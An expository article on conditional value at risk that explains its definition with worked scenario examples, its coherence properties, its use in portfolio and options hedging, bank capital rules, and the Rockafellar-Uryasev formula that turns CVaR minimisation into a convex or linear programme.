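# Conditional Value at Risk: the Rockafellar-Uryasev linear programme for portfolios and its use as a training objective

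## Portfolio losses, value at risk and conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst few per cent of possible outcomes. For example, an investor can estimate a portfolio's 95% monthly CVaR by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of months in a historical record. Banks, insurers and fund managers use CVaR to measure risk, and many also use it to choose what to hold. The second use became much more common after *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999, printed in 2000) gave a formula that makes CVaR easy to minimise. The formula isn't specific to money, and machine-learning researchers also apply it to a model's errors. *Superquantiles at Work* (2022), for example, uses this tail average as a training objective.

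CVaR builds on value at risk (VaR), an older and simpler measure that gives the loss at which the worst outcomes begin. Both are calculated from a list of possible losses.

### From weights to losses

A portfolio's weights are the fractions of its money in each asset. For an investor who only buys, and does not sell borrowed assets, the weights are zero or positive and add up to one. An asset's return over a period is its gain as a share of its starting price, so a share that starts the month at 50 and ends it at 51 has returned 2%. The portfolio's return is the sum of the asset returns, each multiplied by its weight. The loss L is minus that sum:

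L = −(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ)

where wⱼ is the weight of asset j and yⱼ its return. Suppose 60% of the money is in a share fund that falls 5% and 40% is in a bond fund that rises 1%. The portfolio returns −3% + 0.4% = −2.6%, and the loss is 2.6%. Had the share fund risen 5% instead, the loss would have been −3.4%. A negative loss is a gain. The change of sign takes some getting used to, but it puts the bad outcomes at the top of the scale, where a method that minimises things can push them down.

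Next month's returns are unknown, so the calculation uses scenarios, each of which is a possible joint outcome with one return for every asset. A scenario taken from a month when shares and bonds both fell therefore includes both falls. Scenarios can come from historical data. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a paper on optimisation software, gives the example of a pension fund that spreads its capital over eight exchange-traded funds, with 1,255 scenarios, one for each trading day in the record. Scenarios can also be simulated. Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on three holdings (the S&P 500 share index, long-term US government bonds and shares in small companies) by drawing random monthly returns from a joint normal distribution. Each of N scenarios gets probability 1/N unless there is a reason to give some more weight than others.

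Take a portfolio with fixed weights and ten equally likely scenarios for the coming month. The losses in per cent, from best to worst, are

−7, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 6, 12.

Six of the ten outcomes are gains and three are losses. The average gain of 0.2% does not reveal the 12% loss in the worst scenario. Other weights would give different losses in the same ten scenarios, and perhaps a different worst scenario. Any method for choosing weights has to account for these changes in the ranking of scenarios.

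### Value at risk

A quantile is a cut-off in a distribution. The median is the 0.5-quantile, since half of the outcomes lie at or below it. VaR is a quantile of the loss, at a confidence level α that is usually 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. It is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α:

VaR = min { z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ α }

The remaining probability, 1−α, is the tail share. In the example with α = 0.80, VaR is 2%, because eight of the ten losses are at or below 2% and only seven are at or below 0. This means that, with probability 80%, the month's loss will be no more than 2%.

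No scenario has a loss between 2 and 6, so a cut-off of 3 or 5.9 would also have exactly 80% of the outcomes at or below it. VaR is defined as the smallest such cut-off, which is 2. Raising the confidence level from 0.80 to 0.81 moves VaR from 2 to 6. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, called this instability "distressing for a measure of risk" on which enormous sums might depend. Any list of scenarios has such gaps, so VaR computed from one always has these jumps.

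VaR also does not measure how large the losses beyond it are. If the worst loss in the example changes from 12 to 40, VaR at α = 0.80 is still 2. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes VaR as the *minimum* loss in a chosen percentage of worst cases. Acerbi and Tasche found it strange that risk managers ask for this number more often than any other, and thought it more natural to want the *expected* loss in those cases.

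### Conditional value at risk, and why one scenario gets split

That expected loss is CVaR. At α = 0.80, the tail is the worst 20% of scenarios, or two out of ten. The two worst losses are 6 and 12, so CVaR is their average, 9. If the worst loss were 40 instead of 12, CVaR would be 23.

Now take α = 0.75. The tail share is 0.25, so the tail should hold two and a half scenarios. VaR is still 2, because eight losses are at or below 2 and only seven at or below 0. One could average every loss that is at least as large as VaR, namely 2, 6 and 12, and get 6.67. But those three scenarios have a probability of 30%, which is too much. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 9 again, over a set with a probability of 20%, which is too little. The way out is to count half of the scenario on the boundary:

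CVaR = (12 + 6 + 0.5 × 2) / 2.5 = 7.6

With N equally likely scenarios the recipe is always the same. Work out (1−α)N, the number of scenarios in the tail. Add up that many of the worst losses, using a fraction of the last one if the number is not whole, and divide by (1−α)N. Rockafellar and Uryasev also gave the version for unequal probabilities. Sort the losses as z₁ < z₂ < … < z_N, with probabilities p₁ to p_N, and let k be the position at which the running total of the probabilities first reaches α. VaR is z_k, and

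CVaR = [ (p₁ + … + p_k − α) z_k + p_{k+1} z_{k+1} + … + p_N z_N ] / (1−α).

In the example this is (0.05 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.25, or 7.6 as before.

For any loss distribution, CVaR at level α is the mean of the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, with their total probability rescaled to one. If the cut at α falls within an atom, a single value with positive probability, only the part of that probability beyond the cut counts towards the tail. CVaR is therefore a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the losses strictly above it, here 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6.

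The table gives VaR, CVaR and the two unsplit averages for the same ten losses at several confidence levels.

| α | Scenarios in the tail | VaR | Average of losses at or above VaR | CVaR | Average of losses strictly above VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2 | 6.67 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 2 | 6.67 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
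| 0.95 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 | 12 | none |

Splitting a scenario lets CVaR rise continuously with α, whereas the unsplit averages can jump. The average of losses strictly above VaR jumps from 6.67 to 9 as soon as α passes 0.70, stays there until 0.80, and then jumps to 12. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) presents continuity as a practical advantage because a small change in the confidence level cannot change the risk figure dramatically. The unsplit averages can also break the coherence axioms, a set of basic requirements for a measure of risk. The formula that makes minimising CVaR an easy problem yields the split version and neither of the others.

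There is also a statistical argument for the split-scenario value. Acerbi and Tasche proved that the average of the worst 1 − α share of independent outcomes drawn from a distribution converges to this value with probability one as the sample grows. The matching estimate of VaR may not converge. With the ten losses above and α = 0.80, it keeps switching between 2 and 6 however many outcomes one draws, while the tail average converges to 9.

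The last row of the table shows the limits of a small scenario set. At α = 0.95 the tail holds half a scenario, so VaR and CVaR both equal the worst loss on the list, as they do whenever the worst scenario has a probability greater than 1−α. Ten scenarios are too few to describe a 5% tail in more detail. *Scen-Opt* uses 1,255 trading days, and 5% of them is 62.75, so the tail is the 62 worst days plus three quarters of the next one. That split day has only about 1.2% of the weight in the average, so all three ways of averaging would give similar results. The lowest 95% CVaR that the fund could reach was a daily loss of 1.20%.

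Splitting therefore matters most when single loss values have large probabilities. Acerbi and Tasche had in mind portfolios of non-traded loans, where each borrower either pays or defaults, and portfolios that contain derivatives. If the loss has a continuous distribution, every single value has probability zero, and CVaR is the expected loss given that the loss is at least VaR. Many texts give that as the definition, but *Multi-period Value-at-Risk Constrained Portfolio Optimization via DC Programming* (2026) adds the condition that the distribution has no atoms. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) write in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that, "contrary to popular belief", CVaR is not in general the average of the outcomes above VaR.

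### Names for the same number, and two meanings of α

CVaR has several other names. Acerbi and Tasche proved that their *expected shortfall* is the same quantity. They preferred that name because "conditional" suggests the average loss given that some event has happened. CVaR need not be such an average, and in the example no subset of the ten losses averages 7.6. The name *average value at risk* reflects the fact that CVaR equals the mean of VaR over all confidence levels from α to 1. In the example, with α = 0.75, VaR is 2 up to level 0.80, 6 from there to 0.90 and 12 above that, so its mean over the range is again 7.6. *Superquantile* is common in statistics and machine learning. According to *Monge-Kantorovich superquantiles and expected shortfalls with applications to multivariate risk measurements* (2023), it is meant to be a neutral term without financial overtones.

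Other names are more ambiguous. *Tail value at risk* is often a synonym for CVaR, but it has also meant the average of losses at or above VaR, which is 6.67 in the example at α = 0.75. *Mean shortfall* has meant the average of losses strictly above VaR, which is 9. *Mean excess loss* is usually that average minus VaR, which is 7. Rockafellar and Uryasev listed all three as alternative names for CVaR in their first paper, but had to distinguish them in 2002 when they allowed loss distributions with atoms.

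The symbol α is more confusing than the names. Rockafellar and Uryasev in 2002 used it for the confidence level, as does the 2026 paper on multi-period portfolios. Acerbi and Tasche used it for the tail share, as does *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026), so α = 0.95 in the first convention is α = 0.05 in the second. The quickest way to tell them apart is by the fraction in the formula for CVaR, which is 1/(1−α) if α is the confidence level and 1/α if it is the tail share. Acerbi and Tasche also count profits as positive, so their formulas have an extra minus sign. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper uses β for the confidence level and α for the threshold at which the tail starts. *Scen-Opt* also uses α for the threshold, but uses β for the confidence of a separate statistical guarantee.

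In the formulas below, α is the confidence level and ζ is the threshold. Sarykalin and colleagues also use α for the confidence level, but they write expected shortfall as an average of VaR over levels from 0 to α, which is right only if α is the tail share. With their definition of VaR and α = 0.80, that formula would average the eight best outcomes in the example and give a risk of −2.5.

### Optimisation and training

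A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. If a convex function has a local minimum, a point lower than everything near it, that point is also the lowest overall. A portfolio's CVaR is a convex function of its weights, but its VaR generally is not and can have many local minima in which a search gets stuck.

A linear programme minimises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that require other weighted sums to equal, not exceed or not fall below given numbers. The usual portfolio constraints fit this form, since they require the portfolio weights to add up to one, each weight to be non-negative, and the expected return to be at least some target. Standard software solves large linear programmes to a guaranteed optimum. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula turns the search for the portfolio weights with the lowest CVaR over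 a set of scenarios into a linear programme.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a training objective, usually the average error over a set of examples. The gradient measures how steeply the objective rises with each parameter, and the training algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction. Each step normally uses only a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples, to save computation. With CVaR as the objective, the average covers only the worst examples. Machine-learning researchers also call the training objective a "loss", even when no money is involved.

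### Where the idea came from

Stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with uncertain data, developed similar tools before finance did. A chance constraint caps the probability that a quantity exceeds a limit. *On Integrated Chance Constraints* (Klein Haneveld, 1986) studies constraints that cap the expected size of the excess, and the later *Integrated chance constraints* (Klein Haneveld and van der Vlerk) relates them to CVaR models. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) traces CVaR back at least to the optimised certainty equivalent, which values an uncertain future income by choosing the best amount of it to spend in advance.

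In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath published the coherence axioms in full. VaR, by then the standard measure at banks, fails one of them, which gave finance a reason to look for an alternative. Rockafellar and Uryasev published their minimisation formula in 2000. For simplicity they assumed a loss distribution without jumps, which rules out every finite list of scenarios. Their 2002 paper gave the split-scenario definition and proved that the formula holds for it without this restriction. Acerbi and Tasche reached the same conclusion independently.

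## Why portfolio selection penalises the tail with CVaR

Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952 that an investor should set a target expected return and hold the portfolio with the lowest variance among those that reach it. Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, so a month 5% above the mean adds as much to variance as a month 5% below it. An investor who minimises variance therefore avoids unusually large gains as well as unusually large losses.

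Two imaginary funds show how much variance, VaR and CVaR can disagree. Fund A, like a holder of lottery tickets, loses 1% in a month with probability 95% and gains 19% with probability 5%. Fund B, like a seller of insurance, gains 1% with probability 95% and loses 19% with probability 5%. Both have an expected monthly return of zero.

| | Standard deviation | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
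| Fund A | 4.36% | 1% | 1% |
| Fund B | 4.36% | −1% | 19% |

The two variances are equal. VaR makes B look safer, since B gains 1% in 95% of months. Only CVaR includes the 19%.

If the two funds are independent, the lowest-variance mix is half of each, with a standard deviation of 3.08% and a 95% CVaR of 9.5%. An investor who minimises CVaR puts everything into A, which lowers CVaR to 1%. The drawback is that A loses money in 19 months out of 20. CVaR measures only the worst 5% of outcomes, and the return target constrains the other 95% only through their average.

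### Diversification and the coherence axioms

One reason to prefer CVaR to VaR concerns what happens when an investor combines holdings. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a measure ρ applied to losses X and Y, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is no larger than Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
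- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss c to every outcome raises the risk by exactly c.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

Standard deviation is positively homogeneous and subadditive, but it is neither translation invariant nor monotone. It fails monotonicity because a free lottery ticket can never make its owner poorer, yet it raises the standard deviation of the owner's wealth. VaR is monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous, but not subadditive.

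Suppose two independent bonds each lose 100 with probability 4% and otherwise lose nothing. At α = 0.95 each bond has a VaR of 0, because it loses nothing with probability 96%. Together they lose nothing with probability 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, which is less than 95%, and lose 100 or less with probability 99.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. An investor buying two bonds could keep VaR at 0 by buying two of the same one. Minimising VaR would lead to that portfolio, which loses 200 if the issuer defaults.

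The 95% CVaR of one bond averages over a tail of 5%, of which 4% is a loss of 100 and 1% is no loss:

(0.04 × 100 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.05 = 80

For the pair, the tail holds the 0.16% chance that both default and 4.84% of the chance that only one does:

(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160, which is also the CVaR of two bonds from the same issuer.

CVaR is subadditive for any pair of losses X and Y. The CVaR of X + Y is the average of X + Y over its worst 5% of outcomes, which equals the average of X plus the average of Y over those same outcomes. The average of X over those outcomes cannot exceed the CVaR of X, which is the highest average X has over any 5% of outcomes, and the same holds for Y.

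The argument holds only if the tail has a probability of exactly 5%, which is why the scenario at VaR has to be split. Without the split, averaging every loss at or above VaR gives 4 for each bond, because VaR is 0 and the average includes every outcome. The same method gives 102.04 for the pair, more than twelve times the sum of the two separate values.

Subadditivity has been criticised in risk measures that set a company's capital. *Can a coherent risk measure be too subadditive?* (2008) shows that when the capital rule is subadditive, a merger of two firms can increase shortfall risk, the risk of losses beyond the capital held. The merged firm may hold less capital than the two firms did separately, and the reduction can outweigh the benefit of pooling. Merged banks can also spread financial trouble through loans to other banks, a risk outside the two balance sheets. An investor who adds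 a second fund to a portfolio faces neither problem, so the objection matters more for regulation than for choosing portfolio weights.

### Hedging an options portfolio

Options make the difference between VaR and CVaR large, because a seller collects small premiums in most scenarios and pays out heavily in a few. Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper includes such a case from the software firm Algorithmics. The portfolio, built to mimic a position on Japan's Nikkei index, held shares in Komatsu and Mitsubishi and nine options on them. Its one-day losses over 1,000 simulated scenarios fitted a normal distribution poorly.

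The task was to reduce the portfolio's 95% CVaR by changing the size of some positions and leaving the others alone. Rockafellar and Uryasev first adjusted the eleven instruments one at a time, and then adjusted four Komatsu options together. In the joint adjustment, each of the four positions could move anywhere between its original size as a holding and the same size sold short. Some of the results were:

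| Position adjusted | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 657,816 | 2,022,060 |
| Mitsubishi six-month call | −205,927 | 1,183,040 |
| Komatsu call, strike price 900 | −1,200,000 | 593,078 |
| Komatsu call, strike price 670 | −1,220,000 | 385,698 |
| Komatsu call, strike price 760 | −1,200,000 | 363,556 |
| Four Komatsu options together | −1,400,000 | 37,335 |

After the Mitsubishi hedge, the portfolio gains at least 205,927 with probability 95%. In the other 5% of outcomes it loses 1,183,040 on average. The Komatsu calls with strike prices of 900 and 760 give the same VaR to the precision shown, but CVaR is 63% higher with the 900 call.

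Optimising four option positions together cut CVaR to about a tenth of the lowest CVaR achieved by adjusting a single instrument. The optimiser left two of the four positions unchanged, turned a holding of 7,500 calls into a small short position, and reversed a holding of 10,000 puts.

These results are stronger evidence that CVaR is practical than that it selects very different hedges from VaR. With one instrument at a time, minimising CVaR gave hedges close to those that earlier researchers had found by minimising VaR. A search over one position can try every size, but with several positions VaR's many local minima make it hard to minimise, while CVaR stays convex. The figures also come from the same 1,000 scenarios that the optimiser used to choose the hedges, so they probably look better than they would on new scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev did not calculate a minimum-variance hedge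 for comparison.

### When variance, VaR and CVaR choose the same portfolio

If asset returns are jointly normal, every portfolio's loss is normal too, and its mean μ and standard deviation σ describe it completely. VaR and CVaR are then

VaR = μ + z σ

CVaR = μ + [φ(z) / (1−α)] σ

where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. At α = 0.95 the two multipliers of σ are 1.645 and 2.063.

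Suppose the investor requires an expected return of at least R and this target binds, meaning that the best portfolio under each measure earns exactly R. The choice is then among portfolios with a mean loss of −R. When returns are normal and α is above 0.5, VaR and CVaR both equal −R plus a fixed positive multiple of σ, so the portfolio with the lowest σ also has the lowest VaR and CVaR. If the target does not bind, the best portfolio can differ between the three measures even for normal returns, because a higher expected return lowers VaR and CVaR but does not affect variance.

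Rockafellar and Uryasev used this result to check their method against a known answer. They took three assets with normal monthly returns and required an expected return of 1.1% a month. The exact minimum-variance portfolio held 45.2% in the S&P 500, 11.6% in government bonds and 43.2% in small companies, with a 95% CVaR of 11.59%. They then minimised CVaR over 1,000 to 20,000 simulated scenarios at α = 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

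Ordinary random draws gave erratic weights. With 5,000 scenarios at α = 0.99, the method put 63.9% into the S&P 500. The published means and covariances imply that this portfolio's true 99% CVaR is 15.37%, against 15.30% for the exact optimum, so quite different weights have almost the same risk near the optimum. Scenarios from a Sobol sequence, which spreads its points more evenly than random draws, gave more accurate weights. With 20,000 of them at α = 0.95, the weights were within half a percentage point of the exact ones.

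Minimising CVaR could not have helped in this test, because it led towards the minimum-variance portfolio, with added sampling error. The test and the options hedge together show when the choice of risk measure matters, but they do not show how minimum-CVaR and minimum-variance portfolios compare on later market data, where the investor does not know the distribution.

Fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution, are not enough on their own to make CVaR worth using. Rockafellar and Uryasev suggested in 2002 that the agreement between minimising CVaR and minimising variance might extend from normal to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal and some much fatter-tailed distributions. It does when the variance is finite. Under an elliptical distribution, every portfolio's loss has the form μ + σZ, with the same standardised variable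 Z for all portfolios. A fatter-tailed Z raises the multiplier of σ in CVaR equally for every portfolio, so the ranking of portfolios with the same expected loss does not change.

The agreement fails when the shape of the tail differs between portfolios, which happens when some assets have skewed returns or fatter tails than others. Options and bonds that may default are the usual examples.

The possible disagreement has a limit. For a given mean and standard deviation, the highest possible CVaR is

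μ + σ √(α / (1−α))

A tail far from the mean adds to the variance, so a given variance limits how far away the tail can be, and this expression gives that limit. At α = 0.95 the square root is 4.36, slightly more than twice the multiplier for a normal loss. Fund B reaches the limit exactly, while fund A, with the same variance, has a CVaR of only 0.23 standard deviations, so a low variance bounds CVaR only loosely.

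### Choosing the confidence level

An investor who minimises CVaR still has to choose α, with little theory to guide the choice, and the usual values are conventions. The choice can change which portfolio looks safer, as in the table's comparison of two bonds from the same issuer with one bond from each of the two issuers.

| α | VaR, same issuer | VaR, two issuers | CVaR, same issuer | CVaR, two issuers |
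|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 160 | 103.2 |
| 0.97 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 105.3 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 116 |

Diversifying leaves VaR unchanged at the 0.90 level, raises it at 0.95 and lowers it at 0.97. CVaR is never higher for the diversified pair, but at 0.90 diversifying doesn't lower it either. The worst 10% of outcomes include every outcome with a loss, so CVaR at that level is the expected loss divided by 0.1, and diversification does not change the expected loss.

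The CVaR ranking of two portfolios can also reverse as α rises. Suppose one portfolio loses 10 with probability 10%, another loses 30 with probability 2%, and both otherwise break even. At α = 0.90 their CVaRs are 10 and 6, so the second looks safer. At α = 0.95 they are 10 and 12, so the first looks safer. The ranking changes at α = 0.94. Both rankings are valid, because the choice of α depends on how rare a disaster the investor wants to guard against.

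A very high α focuses CVaR on the rarest losses but leaves few scenarios in the tail, which makes the estimate noisier. A low α uses more data but moves CVaR towards the average loss, which it equals at α = 0. An investor can depend less on a single level by calculating the chosen portfolio's CVaR at several levels, or by setting CVaR limits at more than one.

### Bank capital rules

Bank regulators also had to choose a level. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, revised its rules on trading losses after the 2008 financial crisis showed that some banks had too little capital to absorb such losses. It adopted the new framework, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in January 2016 and finalised it in January 2019. For banks that calculate their capital with their own models, the framework replaces VaR at 99% with CVaR, which it calls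 expected shortfall, at 97.5%.

At the new 97.5% level, expected shortfall is close to the 99% VaR for a normal distribution, lying 2.338 standard deviations above the mean loss compared with 2.326 for VaR. The gap widens with fatter tails. For a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of fat-tailed returns, expected shortfall is about 7% larger than VaR. The gap is much greater for a position that loses 100 with probability 0.8% and otherwise nothing. Its 99% VaR is 0, while its 97.5% expected shortfall is 32. Supervisors still use VaR to check banks' models against actual results, partly because expected-shortfall forecasts are harder to score.

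Ten years after the Committee adopted the framework, the largest banking centres still had not fully implemented the change. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), Canada and Japan had implemented the standards by mid-2024, but the US had not made clear when or how it would. The Commission feared that EU banks would be at a disadvantage, so it postponed the rules twice, the second time to 1 January 2027, and had no power to postpone them again.

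The Commission instead adopted temporary relief on 4 June 2026. A bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new framework may apply a multiplier that offsets the increase. The multiplier is recalculated every three months against the bank's current approaches. Banks may also run the new internal-model calculation weekly rather than daily. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, the relief will run for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. For a bank that uses the multiplier, the move to expected shortfall would therefore not raise the total requirement before 2030. Few banks anywhere have adopted the new internal models, which further limits the direct effect of expected shortfall on capital.

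The EU is still preparing its permanent rules. Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that the Commission would start work on them later in the year. In December, Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported that dealers wanted a new correlation parameter to recognise diversification across asset classes. Their request concerns the standardised approach, for which regulators set the formula, and again raises the question of how much credit a capital rule should give for combining risks.

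The UK will apply most of its Basel rules from 1 January 2027, but the new internal-model approach only from 1 January 2028. Banks keep their existing model permissions until then (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). In June 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, was still consulting on adjustments to the new approach (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

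US regulators published a new proposal on 19 March 2026. According to the European Commission, it departs from the Basel trading-book standards and gives no start date. The Federal Reserve (2026) said the same day that the package would bring the country "closer to" fulfilling its commitment to the 2017 Basel III agreement. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Board scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026. Until new rules take effect, large US trading banks continue to calculate their market-risk capital from 99% VaR.

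## The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula

The recipe for CVaR so far has been to find VaR first and then average the losses beyond it. Since the order of the losses depends on the weights, an optimiser would have to find the tail again for every set of weights it tries. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided this with a function of two arguments, the portfolio weights w and a number ζ:

F(w, ζ) = ζ + E[max(L(w) − ζ, 0)] / (1−α)

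Here L(w) is the loss of the portfolio with weights w, and E is the average over all outcomes. The term max(L(w) − ζ, 0) is the part of the loss above ζ, or zero if the loss is at or below ζ. The threshold ζ can be any number.

F works like the cost of a reserve. Suppose an investor sets aside ζ in advance and pays a penalty of 1/(1−α) for each unit of loss that the reserve does not cover. At α = 0.80 the penalty rate is 5. Too small a reserve leads to heavy penalties, and too large a reserve costs more than it saves. The first theorem of the 2000 paper is that VaR is the cheapest reserve and CVaR is its cost:

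CVaR(w) = min over ζ of F(w, ζ)

### Why the minimum is CVaR

Hold the weights fixed and raise ζ by a small amount. The first term of F rises by that amount. The excess falls by the same amount in every outcome where the loss is above ζ, and these outcomes have probability P(L > ζ). The slope of F in ζ is therefore

1 − P(L > ζ)/(1−α) = (P(L ≤ ζ) − α)/(1−α).

When ζ is so low that no loss is at or below it, the slope of F is −α/(1−α). When ζ is very high, the slope is 1. In between, the slope never decreases, because P(L ≤ ζ) can only grow as ζ rises. F is therefore convex, falling and then rising, with its minimum where P(L ≤ ζ) = α. That point is the α-quantile of the loss, which is VaR.

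It remains to find the value of F there. If the loss has a continuous distribution, the losses above VaR have a total probability of 1−α and their average is CVaR. Their average excess over VaR is CVaR − VaR, so the expected excess over all outcomes is (1−α)(CVaR − VaR). Then

F(w, VaR) = VaR + (1−α)(CVaR − VaR)/(1−α) = CVaR.

For the ten losses in the first section (−7, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 6, 12) and α = 0.80, (1−α)N is 2, so F is ζ plus half the total excess of the losses over ζ.

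| ζ | Losses above ζ | Total excess | F | Slope just to the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 9 | 68 | 27 | −3.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 10 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

F reaches its minimum of 9, the average of the two worst losses, at every ζ from 2 to 6. The smallest such ζ, 2, is VaR.

F overestimates CVaR whenever the threshold ζ is wrong, so a badly chosen ζ still gives a cautious estimate. A portfolio's CVaR is therefore within a given limit exactly when at least one ζ brings F within that limit. In their 2002 paper, Rockafellar and Uryasev used this to impose CVaR limits at several confidence levels at once, with a separate threshold for each level.

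Quantile regression, a method for forecasting quantiles, minimises a closely related function. Rockafellar (2007) writes in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* that quantile regression researchers paid little attention to the minimum value because they wanted the quantile at which it occurs.

### Distributions with jumps

In a list of scenarios the slope of F jumps at each loss on the list, and it may never equal zero. The 2002 proof therefore uses two slopes at each ζ. The slope to the right is (P(L ≤ ζ) − α)/(1−α), as before, and the slope to the left is (P(L < ζ) − α)/(1−α). F is at its minimum wherever the left slope is zero or negative and the right slope is zero or positive, which means

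P(L < ζ) ≤ α ≤ P(L ≤ ζ).

At α = 0.80 the whole stretch from 2 to 6 meets this condition. At α = 0.75 only ζ = 2 does. The slope is −0.2 just to the left of 2 and 0.2 just to the right, so F has a kink there, and its value is 2 + 14/2.5 = 7.6. This is the CVaR that the first section reached by counting half of the scenario on the boundary. The agreement is general. Putting ζ = VaR into F and collecting the terms gives

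F(w, VaR) = [ (P(L ≤ VaR) − α) × VaR + S ] / (1−α),

where S is the sum of probability times loss over all losses above VaR. That is the split-scenario definition of CVaR.

The flat stretch also explains why VaR, the point where F is lowest, jumps from 2 to 6 as α passes 0.80. The slope of F between 2 and 6 changes from slightly positive to slightly negative, which moves the lowest point from the left end to the right. CVaR, the minimum value of F, rises only from 8.67 at α = 0.79 to 9.16 at α = 0.81.

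CVaR, the minimum of F over ζ, is continuous in α. For each fixed ζ, F is a straight-line function of 1/(1−α), and the minimum of a family of straight lines is concave and therefore continuous. Rockafellar relates this to the general fact that an optimisation problem's minimum value changes much more smoothly with its inputs than its solution does. Similarly, a small change in the portfolio weights can move VaR a long way but CVaR only a little.

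### Minimising over weights and threshold together

The method rests on the second theorem of the 2000 paper:

min over w of CVaR(w) = min over w and ζ of F(w, ζ)

The proof uses the fact that one can minimise F by finding the best ζ for each w and then choosing the best w. By the first theorem, the minimum over ζ is CVaR(w), so the second step finds the weights with the lowest CVaR. A pair (w\*, ζ\*) therefore minimises F exactly when w\* minimises CVaR and ζ\* is one of the best thresholds for w\*.

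Suppose there are two funds, A and B, ten equally likely months, and α = 0.80. In one month both funds lose 6%. In another A loses 8% and B gains 4%, and in a third A gains 4% and B loses 8%. In the other seven months both gain 1%. Holding only A gives a CVaR of 7%, the average of the 8% and 6% losses. Holding only B gives the same CVaR, but from a different pair of months.

Suppose all the money is in A and ζ = 6. One month's loss exceeds ζ by 2, so F = 6 + 2/2 = 7. Moving half the money into B leaves no loss above 6, and F falls to 6. Lowering ζ to 2 then gives F = 2 + 4/2 = 4, its minimum. These two steps reach the portfolio with the lowest CVaR without ranking the months or identifying the two in the tail. A solver usually changes both variables at once. Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that it can just as well minimise (1−α)F, which avoids dividing by a small number when α is close to 1.

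The joint solution also gives VaR with little extra work. If F has a flat stretch at the best weights, a solver may return any ζ in it, and VaR is then the highest scenario loss that does not exceed this ζ. For the ten losses at α = 0.80, if a solver returns ζ = 4.3, VaR is 2. The VaR found this way is that of the portfolio with the lowest CVaR, and another portfolio may have a lower VaR.

The proof does not require the loss to be convex in w, so the equality also holds when w stands for the parameters of a neural network, whose loss is generally not convex in them. Without convexity, a search is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum.

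### Joint convexity

That guarantee comes from F being convex in w and ζ together, which is true whenever the loss is convex in the weights. Take two pairs (w₁, ζ₁) and (w₂, ζ₂), and mix them in proportions λ and 1−λ to get w = λw₁ + (1−λ)w₂ and ζ = λζ₁ + (1−λ)ζ₂. In every scenario,

L(w) − ζ ≤ λ(L(w₁) − ζ₁) + (1−λ)(L(w₂) − ζ₂)

≤ λ max(L(w₁) − ζ₁, 0) + (1−λ) max(L(w₂) − ζ₂, 0).

The first inequality is the convexity of the loss. The last expression is never negative, so it is also at least as large as max(L(w) − ζ, 0). Averaging over the scenarios, dividing by 1−α and adding ζ gives

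F(w, ζ) ≤ λF(w₁, ζ₁) + (1−λ)F(w₂, ζ₂),

so F is jointly convex. Now let ζ₁ and ζ₂ be the VaRs of the two portfolios. The right-hand side becomes λCVaR(w₁) + (1−λ)CVaR(w₂), and the left-hand side is at least CVaR(w). CVaR is therefore convex in the weights as well.

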